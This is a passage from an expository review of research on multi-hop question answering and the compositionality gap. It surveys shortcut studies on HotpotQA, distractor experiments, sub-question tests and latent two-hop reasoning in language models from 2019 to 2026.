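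If the systems get the first sub-question wrong equally often after finding the bridge entity, such errors could account for about half of CogQA's wrong first answers and four-fifths of DFGN's. This estimate is crude, since a system may have answered the whole question using words that the second sub-question leaves out. But it is large enough to make a single wrong first answer weak evidence about how the system answered the whole question.

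It also weakens the most striking result in the table, that DFGN's success rate was about the same whether or not it answered the first sub-question correctly. This could happen because DFGN never used the bridge entity, or because it did use the entity but its answers to the first sub-question were a poor guide to whether it had found it. Distinguishing these explanations requires changing what the system reads.

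### Shortcuts in HotpotQA

Three groups had already studied HotpotQA in 2019 without asking any sub-questions. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) trained BERT to read each of the ten paragraphs separately and return the answer from whichever paragraph seemed most likely to contain one. The system could not combine two paragraphs, but it scored 67.1 F1 when the top score on the public ranking was 69.8. It still scored 52.1 when the researchers cut every question to five words, starting from the question word.

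People can skip a hop too. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.4 F1 when given all ten paragraphs, and another group scored 82.1 without one of the two paragraphs that each question was written to require.

To find out why, the researchers sorted 100 bridge questions by hand. Only 27 needed both hops. In 35, the distractor paragraphs were too weak. One of these questions asks for the former name of the animal that a Congolese nature reserve was set up to protect. Only one of the ten paragraphs is about an animal, the bonobo, so a reader can ignore the reserve. Another 26 contained redundant conditions. One describes the founder of Kaiser Ventures as an industrialist known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, but the company has only one founder, so the description isn't needed to identify him. Eight were ordinary single-hop questions, and the remaining four had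 faulty or ambiguous answers.

A system that reasons through the hops may have to find the bridge entity, but a careful reader could answer many of these questions without going through the hops. Tang and colleagues' annotators removed questions that needed only one hop, which should have eliminated the single-hop questions and perhaps many of the redundant ones. But the annotators saw only the two source paragraphs, not the eight distractors, so they couldn't tell whether the distractors were too weak. Weak distractors probably still allowed a shortcut on a good share of the 1,000 questions.

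In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested two models that scored each sentence separately for whether it contained the answer. The better model picked a correct sentence for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions and the simpler one for 45.4%, against 5.4% for a random choice. For example, one question asks for the city where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office, and a single sentence describes a hotel company "with its head office in Delhi". As Chen and Durrett point out, the percentages probably overstate how well a model could answer from one sentence, because some sentences contain several plausible answers that can only be told apart using the wider context.

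These two studies show that shortcuts were available, but not that systems used them. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, tested whether systems did by removing the shortcuts. They found a shortcut in 26 of 50 bridge questions. In their main example, the question is what the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel was voted by the football body IFFHS in 1992. Only one paragraph mentions such a vote, so a reader can find the answer, "World's Best Goalkeeper", without knowing who the father is.

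Jiang and Bansal made altered copies of the paragraph containing the answer, replacing the answer with a similar one and the person's name with an unrelated one. One question asks what someone's father was voted by the IFFHS in 1992, and the altered copy gives "World's Best Defender". A model that has identified Peter Schmeichel as the father can ignore the copy, but one that only looks for a 1992 IFFHS vote now has two candidates. With such copies among the ten paragraphs, a strong system of the time fell from 42.3% to 26.7% exact match. In 96.3% of the cases where the copies turned a right answer into a wrong one, the new answer overlapped with one of the fake paragraphs, so general confusion from the changed paragraphs is not a good explanation for the errors.

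They also built a two-hop system and trained it to point to the bridge entity before answering. This training raised its score from 43.3% to 47.7% on the normal questions and from 31.8% to 34.7% on the altered ones. But the altered paragraphs lowered its score by about as many points with the training as without it, so learning to find the bridge entity did not stop the system from using the shortcut.

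Jiang and Bansal did not test DFGN, but *Ask to Understand* (2022) reports that DFGN's performance also declines significantly on their altered questions. This supports the view that DFGN often skipped the first hop, and the evidence doesn't depend on DFGN's answers to sub-questions. A test combining the two methods is still needed. If wrong first answers mark shortcuts, the fake paragraphs should cause the most errors on those multi-hop questions that the system answered correctly despite getting the first sub-question wrong. Tang and colleagues didn't run that comparison.

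### The same test with pictures

Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues (2020), in *SQuINTing at VQA Models*, ran a similar test on systems that answer questions about pictures. Their main questions require some reasoning, such as "Is the banana ripe enough to eat?", and the sub-questions are only about what is visible, such as "Are the bananas mostly green or yellow?" They collected 238,000 sub-questions. These questions have no bridge entity, and answering the main question also requires background knowledge, such as what color ripe bananas are.

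To check the sub-questions, the researchers asked people to answer the main question from the sub-questions and their answers, without the picture. At least two out of three people got it right for 89.3% of the questions, while accuracy was 52% for people who had neither the picture nor the sub-questions. So the sub-answers are usually sufficient. The researchers did not try to show that they are necessary, because that would mean thinking of every possible way to answer each main question.

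They then tested Pythia, a leading system from 2018, and sorted its answers into four quadrants. Each percentage is a share of all pairs of a main question and a sub-question.

| Main question | Sub-question | Share | Selvaraju and colleagues' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 50.1% | Consistent with good reasoning |
| right | wrong | 19.7% | Probably a shortcut or luck |
| wrong | right | 17.4% | A failure of reasoning |
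| wrong | wrong | 12.8% | A failure of perception, which could explain the wrong main answer |

When Pythia answered the main question correctly, it got the sub-question wrong 28.3% of the time. In 9% of the cases with a correct main answer, it got every sub-question wrong. Lucky guesses are a bigger concern here than with HotpotQA, since many of the questions have only two possible answers. Pythia answered the main question correctly 74% of the time when it got the sub-question right, and still did so 61% of the time when it got the sub-question wrong.

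Selvaraju and colleagues note that a system with a right main answer and a wrong sub-answer may have relied on something else in the picture, such as black spots on the banana. Elsewhere they suggest that the system may use the banana's colour to judge ripeness but fail to connect that colour with the word "yellow". If so, it has found and used the relevant fact but can't report it, which the argument from a wrong sub-answer assumes cannot happen.

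Training Pythia on the sub-questions reduced the share of right main answers with a wrong sub-answer from 28.3% to 23.8%. With SQuINT, a method that also trains the system to focus on the same parts of the picture for both questions, the share fell to 23.2%. Accuracy on the main questions barely changed. But on a balanced set of sub-questions, designed so that a system can't gain by exploiting answer biases, the share was 24.3% before this training, 25.4% after training on the sub-questions and 24.2% with SQuINT. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning which answers are common rather than from better reasoning.

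### An early language model on the same questions

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave Tang and colleagues' 1,000 questions to Llama-2-13B, an open language model from 2023. They showed it a few worked examples but did not train it on HotpotQA. Unlike DFGN and DecompRC, it scored much higher on the sub-questions (74.3 and 69.3 F1) than on the composed questions (42.7 F1). It got at least one sub-question wrong for about 21% of the composed questions it answered correctly. That is well below the rates for the 2019 systems, but some of the difference is due to looser scoring, since Bhuiya and colleagues counted any answer with an F1 above 0.5 as right, a less strict standard than partial match.

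Jiang and Bansal's fake paragraphs didn't lower the language models' scores. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 F1 without them and 51.7 with them, and two larger open models also held steady. Simple word matching therefore doesn't explain well how these models got their answers. When the researchers removed the paragraph needed for the first hop, Llama-2-13B still scored 44.2 F1, compared with 68.7 on the original questions. They interpreted this as evidence of shortcuts. That may be partly right, but language models are usually pretrained on Wikipedia, so Llama-2-13B may have memorized the missing fact, or it may have learned a different shortcut from names that often occur together in its training text.

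Bhuiya and colleagues then made more convincing fakes by changing one detail in a sub-question and having GPT-4 write a pair of paragraphs that lead step by step to a wrong answer. One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game developed by Bally Midway. The fake paragraphs describe another 1983 vehicular combat game, developed by Atari, and name Jonathan Fields as the creator of its 2003 remake. GPT-4 had answered the original question correctly, but with the fakes present it answered "Jonathan Fields". People in a user study had no difficulty with such questions. GPT-3.5's score fell from 77.2 to 52.7 F1, and GPT-4's fell by 14 points with four fake paragraphs.

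These errors are not good evidence that the models skip hops. The easiest way to arrive at Jonathan Fields is to go from the description to a game and from the game to its remake, overlooking the developer. The three open models also lost more points when the fake paragraphs formed a connected chain than when they came from different chains (15.2 points against 7.0 for Llama-2-13B). Connecting the fakes should not affect a model that ignores the links between paragraphs. GPT-3.5 is the exception, with slightly larger losses from the unconnected fakes (25.2 points against 23.8).

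## Right answers to both parts, wrong answer to the whole

When a model gets both sub-questions right but the composed question wrong, researchers have taken this as a sign that it can't combine facts it has. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a model that correctly named Mexico as the country where the brewer Modelo makes Corona Light, and Felipe Calderón as the president of Mexico in 2011. But when asked who was president in 2011 of the country where Modelo makes Corona Light, it answered "Juan Manuel Santos", who was president of Colombia.

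The wrong answer names someone who held the right office in the right year, and it would be correct if Modelo made the beer in Colombia. The model may have inferred the wrong country from the beer's name, or it may have named a plausible president without identifying a country. We can't tell which from the answer alone.

### UnifiedQA and RAG on ComplexWebQuestions

The example comes from a test of two models from 2020, both far behind current ones. UnifiedQA answered closed-book. RAG normally retrieves passages and then generates an answer from them, but the researchers supplied the passages and tested only the generator. They had fine-tuned both models on composed questions and sub-questions, so both kinds should have been familiar. The table gives the percentage of questions in each of the eight groups, with answers scored by exact match.

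| Whole | First part | Second part | UnifiedQA | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | right | 18 | 36 |
| right | right | wrong | 1 | 3 |
| right | wrong | right | 13 | 18 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 2 | 3 |
| wrong | right | right | 3 | 5 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 11 | 15 |
| wrong | wrong | right | 15 | 6 |
| wrong | wrong | wrong | 37 | 14 |

When UnifiedQA answered both sub-questions correctly, it still got the multi-hop question wrong in 15% of cases, compared with 12% for RAG. These compositionality gaps are similar to those of the three 2019 systems that Tang and colleagues tested (about 9% to 18%). Such failures occurred on only 3% of all questions for UnifiedQA and 5% for RAG. They made up about 5% and 12%, respectively, of the multi-hop questions that the systems got wrong.

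The difference between the two models' gaps could be due to chance. UnifiedQA answered all 3,519 evaluation questions, but RAG's published percentages are consistent with a set of only 814, probably the ones for which the researchers found suitable passages. That makes roughly 110 failures for UnifiedQA and 40 for RAG. RAG was also given four passages instead of two when it answered a composed question, so it may have failed on some because it couldn't find the answer in the longer text.

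The next table breaks the results down by question type.

| Type | Gap, UnifiedQA | Gap, RAG | Whole right with only second part right, UnifiedQA | Whole right with only second part right, RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 11% | 11% | 61% | 92% |
| Conjunction | 19% | 18% | 45% | 75% |
| Superlative | 36% | 25% | 30% | 42% |
| Comparison | 57% | 0% | 24% | 55% |
| All | 15% | 12% | 46% | 75% |

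The gaps for superlatives and comparisons mean little because they rest on so few questions. UnifiedQA got both parts right on only about 22 superlatives and 7 comparisons, and RAG on about 4 and 1. The higher gap for conjunctions is better supported, but it may not reflect a special difficulty in combining facts. The second sub-question of a conjunction lists the candidates, which makes it easier to get right by luck. In one case, a model correctly listed the years the Detroit Pistons won the championship (1989, 1990 and 2004). It also correctly picked the two finals that ended 4–1 from those three, which takes less knowledge than naming them unprompted. Asked the whole question, it answered 2002, which wasn't on its list.

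Both models also answered many composed questions correctly without getting both sub-questions right. UnifiedQA answered 33% of the composed questions correctly, but got both sub-questions right for only 21%. For RAG, the figures were 60% and 41%. As with the 2019 systems, the second sub-question mattered more. When UnifiedQA got only the second sub-question right, it answered the composed question correctly 46% of the time, compared with 8% when it got only the first right. For RAG, the figures were 75% and 15%. One model answered that the Indianapolis Colts won American football's 2006 NFC championship, when the Seattle Seahawks did, but still named the Seahawks' stadium when asked where the winner of that game plays.

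Some of these cases look less like shortcuts. One first sub-question asks who led France in 2012, and the reference answer lists both Nicolas Sarkozy and François Hollande. A model that named only Sarkozy got the sub-question wrong, but it needed only Sarkozy to answer the whole question. Incomplete lists don't explain compositions well, though, because these usually have a single bridge entity. On compositions, RAG did as well on the whole question when it missed the first part (92%) as when it got both parts right (89%).

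If a shortcut can give the right answer to the whole question when the model has missed the first fact, it can do the same when the model has both facts. When RAG got both parts right, it also got the whole question right 88% of the time, but not all of those answers came from combining facts. It may therefore have failed to combine them much more often than the 12% gap suggests. UnifiedQA's results are better evidence of combining facts, because it answered 89% of compositions correctly when it got both parts right, compared with 61% when it got only the second part right.

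### Direct and chain answers

Jiang and colleagues also compared each model's direct answers with its chain answers. In a separate run from the final answer, they prompted the models for an intermediate answer to the composed question and compared it with the answer to the first sub-question. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the two answers agreed.

| Type | Intermediate answers, UnifiedQA | Final answers, UnifiedQA | Intermediate answers, RAG | Final answers, RAG |
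|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | 58.92 | 43.24 | 86.47 | 67.46 |
| Conjunction | 44.46 | 33.51 | 67.98 | 68.47 |
| Superlative | 38.74 | 26.70 | 60.00 | 43.33 |
| Comparison | 47.49 | 11.42 | 55.88 | 35.29 |
| All | 50.81 | 36.12 | 79.61 | 65.48 |

Consistency, measured as agreement between the chain answer and the direct answer, was thus 36% for UnifiedQA and 65% for RAG. UnifiedQA's figure was low partly because most of its answers were wrong, and two wrong answers have no particular reason to match. Its chain answers were right 32% of the time and its direct answers 31%.

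RAG gave the same intermediate answer both ways on 86% of compositions but the same final answer on only 67%. So on at least 19% of compositions, it named the same bridge entity both times and still reached different final answers. For UnifiedQA, the figure is at least 16%. In these cases, the model could name a bridge entity when prompted for one, but either did not use it to answer the whole question or went wrong after that point.

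### Training without composed questions

In another experiment, the researchers varied the models' training data. The table gives exact-match scores for the first sub-question, the second sub-question and the whole question.

| Training material | UnifiedQA: first / second / whole | RAG: first / second / whole |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-questions and composed questions | 32.91 / 49.13 / 33.25 | 58.72 / 65.11 / 60.32 |
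| Sub-questions only | 33.28 / 49.33 / 17.02 | 59.83 / 68.55 / 34.03 |
| Sub-questions, single and concatenated | 31.91 / 48.25 / 25.69 | 61.06 / 64.13 / 53.93 |
| Database queries only | 19.04 / 34.67 / 24.84 | 49.51 / 58.48 / 51.60 |
| Concatenated sub-questions and database queries | 32.76 / 48.51 / 27.14 | 57.37 / 62.53 / 53.07 |

Without composed questions in training, both models answered the sub-questions about as well as before, but their accuracy on whole questions fell by almost half. Jiang and colleagues don't report the gap for these runs, but we can estimate it. If the models still got both parts right on 21% and 41% of questions, the gap must have been at least 17% to 19%, even if they got both parts right on every whole question they answered correctly. If the correct answers to whole questions were spread across the groups as before, the gap would have been 50% or more.

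The researchers made each concatenated question by putting the two sub-questions side by side, with a placeholder for the bridge entity, and trained the model to give the final answer. This recovered about half of what UnifiedQA had lost on the whole questions and three-quarters of what RAG had lost. So RAG had mostly lacked practice in going from two questions to one answer, and it could get that practice without naturally worded examples. Because the concatenated questions also came from ComplexWebQuestions, the scores don't show whether the models learned to combine facts or learned that dataset's shortcuts.

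The database queries are the single-hop and composed questions written in the query language SPARQL. UnifiedQA trained only on these queries was much worse at the sub-questions than UnifiedQA trained only on sub-questions, but better at the composed questions (24.84 against 17.02). Success on the composed questions depended heavily on the form of the training questions, as well as on how many sub-questions the model could answer.

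The skill also transferred badly. When the same researchers tested the normally trained models on Tang and colleagues' HotpotQA questions, UnifiedQA got almost everything wrong, scoring below 2. RAG scored 31.55 on the first sub-questions, 21.66 on the second and 6.15 on the full questions.

### Comparing dates

In *How Well Do Multi-hop Reading Comprehension Models Understand Date Information?*, Ho, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) tested models on questions such as "Who was born first, George Washington or Lawrence Washington?" Their dataset, HieraDate, splits each question into sub-questions that ask for the two dates and others that ask whether one comes before or after the other. Questions about who lived longer also have sub-questions about each person's age at death. The passages contain all the dates.

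The graph-based system HGN was fine-tuned on composed questions and sub-questions together. On the 425 test questions that only require comparing two dates, HGN found 97.3% of the dates and compared dates correctly every time. But it got only 81.2% of these composed questions right by exact match.

Ho and colleagues report these scores separately, but they are high enough to estimate the gap within a few points. HGN missed about 23 of the 850 dates, two per question, so it got both dates right on at least 402 questions. It answered 345 of the full questions correctly. It therefore got at least 57 of those 402 questions, or 14%, wrong despite having both dates right, and the gap can't be above about 20%. Some of the gap comes from wording, since HGN's score on the full questions rises to 85.7 with partial credit. HGN also had to match the earlier date to a person's name, which no sub-question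 tests.

The other system they tested, NumNet+, had the reverse problem. It scored only 36 F1 when asked for a person's age from full dates, yet it answered 95% of the composed questions correctly overall, and about 81% of those about who lived longer. It could subtract years (94%), and a difference in years is usually enough to tell who lived longer.

HieraDate also shows how much sub-question scores can depend on training. Before any training on HieraDate, HGN scored 96 F1 when asked for dates. After training only on composed questions, whose answers are names, it scored zero, presumably because it had learned to answer everything with a name. Xie and colleagues never fine-tune on sub-questions, so their method is more vulnerable to this problem than Jiang and colleagues'.

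### Adding the facts first

In all these tests, the researchers had to find out which facts a model already had. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) instead added the facts themselves, using five versions of BERT and of RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining. They fine-tuned each model on every single-hop fact the test would need, then on composed questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?" Each question came with three possible answers, so guessing would score 33%.

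The models' best scores ranged from 46% to 53%, while a simpler network without this pretraining reached 54% and people scored 85%. Deleting almost everything except the name from each question hardly lowered the models' scores, which suggests that they were choosing the more plausible option without working out what the question meant. However, these scores include any questions for which a model hadn't retained both facts.

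Another task in *oLMpics* needs no stored facts. Without fine-tuning, RoBERTa-large correctly identified which of two people was older or younger 98% of the time. When it had to identify whether the first, second or third of three people was the oldest, it scored 29%, no better than chance, and training on examples raised this only to 49%. The three-person question also requires the model to report a position in a list, so it doesn't test combining alone.

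Misra, Nogueira dos Santos and Shakeri (2023), in *Triggering Multi-Hop Reasoning for Question Answering in Language Models*, trained T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model, on about 95,000 facts, with a name and a relation as input and the answer as output. The model memorised about 96% of them. The training raised its score on ordinary single-hop questions from 8.8% to 43.6%, but its score on two-hop questions rose only from 12.9% to 13.5%.

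The 96% overstates what the model could use, so the result is weaker evidence of a failure to combine facts than Misra and colleagues suggest. The model answered fewer than half of the single-hop questions correctly. If those successes were spread at random, it would have had both parts right for only about 19% of the two-hop questions, which makes its score of 13.5% less surprising. The researchers raised that score to 29.4% without changing the model's weights, by training short sequences of input vectors that made it write out the path from the first entity to the answer.

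Three more recent studies report much larger gaps. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* describes small models trained from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. For half of these people, the pretraining text could also include composed facts, such as where someone's friend was born. After fine-tuning, the models got every composed question about the other half wrong, even when they had both parts right, a gap of 100%. For the people whose composed facts could appear in the text, the gap was 40% to 56% in the versions of the text that helped at all. Even when the models answered these questions correctly, they may have memorised the composed fact rather than combined the two parts.

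Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found almost the same thing with larger models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. They fine-tuned the models on pairs of invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. To teach the models to combine facts, the training data for 450 pairs also included composed questions with answers. For the other 243 pairs, the training data included only the individual facts. The models recalled those facts almost perfectly and usually answered the composed questions about them correctly when they could write out the steps. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance.

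Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, fine-tuned three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on a changed fact, such as a person's new citizenship, and then asked a question that depends on it, such as who that person's head of state is. The models recalled the new fact 97% to 100% of the time and already knew the second fact, such as who leads the new country, 86% to 91% of the time, but they answered only about 30% of the combined questions correctly. If those rates hold for the same questions, the models failed at least about 64% of the combined questions for which they knew both facts.

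The failure rate therefore depends mostly on how the model got the facts. When the facts came from pretraining or supplied passages, and the fine-tuning included composed questions, the model got the whole question wrong in roughly 10% to 20% of the cases where it got both parts right. When the model had learned the facts one at a time from invented or altered material, it got the whole question wrong in most such cases, and sometimes in all of them.

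### The argument from known parts to failed composition

The argument that a model cannot compose has more steps than it seems to:

1. The model answers both sub-questions correctly.
2. If it does, it has both facts in a form that it can use when answering the composed question.
3. The composed question requires nothing except those two facts and combining them.
4. The model's answer to the composed question is really wrong, not just a victim of strict scoring or one unlucky attempt.
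5. So the model failed to combine two facts that were available to it.
6. A model that fails in this way cannot combine facts.

The step from one failure to a general inability is the weakest. A gap of 15% can't support it, since the model may well have combined the facts in many of the other cases. Even a gap near 100% is not enough, as Balesni and colleagues found when they changed the facts. Their models could combine an invented fact with one from pretraining. After learning that a fictional Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite programming language. No pretraining text could have contained that answer, so the model must have combined the two facts. Models also succeeded with two invented facts when both appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, so the failure was limited to facts learned separately in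 fine-tuning.

A model that can recall a fact may also be unable to use it. Shi changed how fine-tuning stored the new fact inside the network, without training on any multi-hop questions, and accuracy on multi-hop questions rose from about 30% to between 62% and 71%. If the model had originally failed because it could not combine facts, storing one fact differently should not have helped so much. Storing facts in a usable form could be counted as part of the ability to compose, but then the claim is about how a model learns, and it no longer follows that the model cannot reason with what it has learned.

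The premises about the question and the scoring have to be checked against the test itself. In HieraDate, for example, the whole question requires an extra step from date to name that the sub-questions don't. In ComplexWebQuestions, right answers to both sub-questions may not show that a model has both facts, because it can pick the right candidate from a list without knowing the second fact. Talmor and colleagues treat success on one of their tasks as evidence that a model has the skill, but warn that a failure could also come from missing background knowledge or the phrasing of the question.

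## The compositionality gap in prompted language models

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They prompted GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI introduced in 2020, rather than fine-tuning it. Their main dataset, Compositional Celebrities, has about 8,700 questions of 17 kinds. In most of them, the bridge entity is the country where a celebrity was born, and the question asks for something like its capital or calling code. In the rest, the bridge entity is the year of birth, and the question asks, for example, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature that year. Many texts give each fact, but few people would have had a reason to write down the combination, so Press and colleagues expected that the models would have to work out the answer.

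The gap was roughly 40% for every size of GPT-3. Larger models answered more of the individual sub-questions correctly, but when they answered both sub-questions correctly, they got the combined question wrong about as often as smaller models did.

Press and colleagues narrowed the gap by having the models write out intermediate steps before answering. In chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes its reasoning and then the answer. In self-ask, their own method, the model writes a follow-up question, answers it, and repeats this until it can answer the original question. This resembles a chain answer, except that the model chooses the sub-questions itself and can see its earlier steps. Press and colleagues also tried both methods on Bamboogle, a small set of more varied two-hop questions that they wrote by hand.

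The 40% figure describes models that are now several generations old, but the difference between answering immediately and reasoning in writing still matters. A model that answers immediately has to find the bridge entity and use it without writing it down, which is called latent reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can write down the bridge entity and then answer what amounts to a single-hop question. The same model can have a large gap when it answers immediately and almost none when it reasons in writing.

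### Larger models answering at once

Khandelwal and Pavlick measured the gap again in 2025 with newer models. Each prompt in their 18 tasks gives ten example pairs rather than a question, then the first half of another pair for the model to complete. In one task, each pair is a book title and the author's birth year. For Llama 3 3B, a small open model, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task.

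On four selected tasks, the gap fell as models grew, from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model (1 billion parameters) to 39% for the largest (405 billion), and from 74% to 49% across the OLMo 2 family (1 to 32 billion). The improvement slowed with size, and there was none between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the instruction-tuned 405-billion-parameter version. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 41% for DeepSeek-V3.

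The gap shrank with scale here, but not in GPT-3. The difference could be due to the models or to the tasks. Only two of the four tasks are about facts in the usual sense (the capital of the country a park is in, and the birth year of a book's author). The other two are adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and giving the Spanish for a word's antonym. The antonym task probably inflates the gap somewhat, because many words have several antonyms. A model might give the expected antonym when asked for it alone, but translate a different one when asked for the Spanish, and be marked wrong for an equally good answer.

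### Questions with no shortcut in the training text

Shortcuts can also make the gap look too small. Yang and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could correctly answer "the United States" without working out that the year was 1984, because many texts about her also mention that country.

They checked Compositional Celebrities for this problem by searching Dolma, a public collection of training text. The celebrity's name and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of all questions and 100% of questions about capitals. GPT-3's gap, like RAG's, may therefore understate how often the model failed to combine facts. The search doesn't prove that GPT-3 had learned those pairings, since one shared document among more than four billion may have little effect.

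Yang and colleagues built a replacement, SOCRATES, with 7,232 questions. They began with facts that are well known individually but unlikely to appear together. They removed every question where any name for the starting person or institution appeared in the same document as any name for the answer. Most developers don't publish their training text, so the researchers searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public collections instead.

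Some bridge entities are still easy to guess. For example, the name of the University of Washington is enough to place it in the United States. The researchers asked two language models to guess the country from the name alone, and dropped the question if either succeeded. They kept questions like the one about the national anthem of the country where the Royal University of Law and Economics is based (Cambodia).

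The scoring excludes two more kinds of right answer. An answer doesn't count if the model writes the bridge entity first, because it has then reasoned in writing. It also doesn't count if the model gives the same answer when the starting name is missing from the question. For instance, Qwen 2 72B correctly answered that Albert Einstein won the physics prize in the year the actress Turid Balke was born, but it also answered "Albert Einstein" when the question didn't mention her. This second rule may exclude some answers that the model reached properly, so the success rates are probably a little too low.

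The researchers tested 41 models. The table gives the results for the best two when they answered immediately. Each figure is the percentage of composed questions the model got right, among those for which it knew both facts, so the compositionality gap is 100% minus the figure.

| Model | Bridge entity is a country | Bridge entity is a year | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.6 | 6.7 | 8.4 |
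| GPT-4o | 84.5 | 5.7 | 7.6 |

The overall figures are low because, after filtering, countries are the bridge entity in only 166 of the 7,232 questions, while years are the bridge entity in 6,975. If the proportions had been reversed, the same models would have scored about 80%. GPT-4o's compositionality gap was about 92% on SOCRATES as a whole, 16% on its country questions, and 49% on Khandelwal and Pavlick's four tasks, so a single figure for the model would mean very little.

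The success on country questions seems to be real. To check further, Yang and colleagues used Google Search to remove questions whose starting name and answer appeared together anywhere on the indexed web. Only five models had enough questions left to score, but their success rates fell by an average of just 3% relative to their previous values.

It is less clear why years are so much harder. The researchers suggest that facts about countries appear together more often in pretraining data, but they call this untested. The two groups of questions also ask for different kinds of facts about the bridge entity. The country questions mostly ask for anthems and numeric country codes, while the year questions mostly ask for prizewinners and host cities, so the type of bridge entity may not be the only cause.

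They also made a set with nearly the same mix of question types but none of the precautions, to see how much the filtering mattered. On average, models did about three times as well on this set.

For one model, OLMo 7B, the researchers could use the actual training text instead of substitute documents, because its developers had published it in the order the model saw it. The researchers looked at questions whose starting name and answer never occurred in the same training sequence. OLMo learned both facts for 110 of these questions at some point, and it answered 13 of the composed questions correctly at some point. In 12 of those 13 cases, it began answering the composed question correctly only after it had learned both facts. The number is small, but this is about as direct as evidence from answers can be that a model combined two facts it had learned separately.

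### What newer models can do without writing

Models have since become much better at answering multi-hop questions without writing out their reasoning. In a January 2026 test of this ability, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, while GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did clearly better than chance on four-hop questions.

The questions are built to make guessing and memorisation difficult. Each first asks for a number, such as the age at which a person died, the atomic number of an element, or the number of representatives a US state has in Congress, and then uses that number to look up another fact. For example, one question asks which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Other questions use the number to identify a US state by the order in which it joined the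 union, or add it to 1900 and ask who won an Oscar or a Nobel Prize for that year. A third hop might ask for the state's motto or the winner's birthday.

The two facts are unrelated, so a model is unlikely to have seen them together. Each type of question also has many possible answers, so a model that always gave the most common one would score below 5%. But the questions aren't very diverse, and the scores depend on which facts they use. On a set limited to better-known facts, Claude Opus 4's two-hop score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 60% to 53%.

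The higher scores also depend on filler tokens, which are extra, uninformative text. Here, the filler was the numbers from 1 to 300, placed after the question in the prompt.

| Model | Two hops, no filler | Two hops, filler | Three hops, no filler | Three hops, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The network performs a round of computation for every token it reads, so the filler gives it more computation before it has to answer. Repeating the question several times helped by a similar amount. Neither method counts as written reasoning, because the added text is fixed in advance and the model can't use it to record the bridge entity. But the results show that a model can fail to combine two facts under one prompt and succeed under another that adds no information.

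Gemini 3 Pro's scores could be too high because Google offers no way to switch off the model's reasoning. The tester supplied the beginning of each reply so that the model had to continue straight to the answer, and marked a response wrong if it came back with any reasoning. The service may still have sometimes reasoned without returning the text. The tester put the chance that this inflated the scores significantly at a little under 10%. One reason to doubt this inflation is that Gemini 3 Pro still failed the four-hop questions, which hidden reasoning should have made much easier.

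These percentages are close to one minus the compositionality gap, but they aren't the same measure because they include any questions for which a model can't recall the individual facts. The test's assumption that models can recall these facts held for Claude Opus 4.5, which answered 99.7% of the single-hop questions correctly and 96.8% of the composed questions when it could reason in writing. If Gemini 3 Pro recalls the facts equally well, its gap on two-hop questions is about 40% with filler and 54% without. If it can't recall some of the facts, the gap is smaller. For an older model such as GPT-4, missing facts could explain more of the errors.

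A gap of 40% doesn't mean there has been no progress since GPT-3, because these questions are much harder to answer by a shortcut. SOCRATES is a better comparison because most of its questions also have a number as the intermediate answer, in this case a year. GPT-4o succeeded on only about 6% of those with a year. The comparison is still rough, because SOCRATES questions often start with the birth year of an obscure person.

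Some of the remaining difficulty seems to come from recalling facts midway through a chain rather than from following the chain. When the prompt included tables of all the possible facts for each hop, and repeated the question and tables, Claude Opus 4.5 immediately gave correct answers to every two-hop and three-hop question and to more than three-quarters of the four-hop questions.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from later in 2026, can follow longer chains. One series of questions keeps the same final steps and adds more steps before them. To answer, the model has to work out which inventor gave a city's airport its name, count the letters in his surname, and name the element that has this count as its atomic number. The simplest version names the city, Belgrade. The others describe it, at increasing length, as the capital furthest down a river.

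| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name | 100% | 30% |
| Furthest capital down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Furthest capital down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Furthest capital down the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

OpenAI recorded no reasoning tokens for any of these answers. Each percentage comes from asking one question 20 to 50 times, so it doesn't measure how the model would do on other questions of the same length. But the series resembles a test of the gap. Astra always completed the chain when the question started from Belgrade, so its failures on the other versions came from having to identify Belgrade first. It surely also knows where Einstein was born, yet having to work that out cut its success rate from 62% to 20%.

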